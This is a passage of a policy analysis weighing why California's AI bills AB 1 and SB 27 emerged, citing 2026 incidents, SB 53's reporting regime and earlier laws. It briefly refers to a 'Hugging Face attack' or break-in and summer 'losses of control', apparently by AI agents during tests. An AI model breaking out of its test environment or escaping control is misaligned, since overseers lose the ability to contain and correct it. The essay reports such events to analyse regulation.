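The incidents of 2026 are the explanation with the most direct support. Bauer-Kahan cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for AB 1, and she would widen the definition of a reportable incident to include that summer's losses of control. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier, but that this barrier "has been overcome by events". He now supports the bill, though he would previously have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

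Still, the incidents can't explain everything, because the Illinois audits, McNerney's bill and the proposed state commission all predate them, and SB 1047 included shutdown and audit duties in 2024. The main change after July was in who supported such ideas. Bonta's department is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author of AB 1, according to Mowshowitz. Some employees of the companies concerned also welcomed the bills, including OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who supports both.

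The limits on computing power also reflect a worry that did not come from the break-in. Becker told Focal News that AI self-improvement could bring an "explosive growth in capabilities" beyond human control. A rule aimed only at preventing another Hugging Face attack would have focused on isolating agents during tests. Rapid progress in AI and companies' plans to automate their research explain SB 27 better than the break-in does.

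SB 53 influenced what the bills contain more than why they appeared. AB 1 amends its text, and both AB 1 and SB 27 rely on the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53. The law also gave critics a specific failure to point to. Before it existed, they could say only that companies might hide dangerous incidents, but in 2026 they could ask whether the law had required anyone to report a widely known attack.

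That is some support for starting with transparency, although its defenders expected SB 53 to supply evidence about AI. Its most useful lesson so far is about the law itself, since the public learned about the break-in even though no one had a clear duty to report it. The bills might also have come sooner if Newsom had signed SB 1047, or later if its failure had discouraged further attempts, so the fact that SB 53 came first doesn't show that it led to them.

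The older use restrictions explain the least about AB 1 and SB 27, which use neither the consent forms of the biometric laws nor the labels of the deepfake laws. The officials promoting the two bills cite AI incidents and SB 53 instead. Bonta also supports a proposal that is more like the older laws, a ban on selling sensitive personal data for AI training. It resembles Illinois's 2008 ban on selling biometric data, and it regulates what companies may do with people's data rather than how dangerous a model may be.
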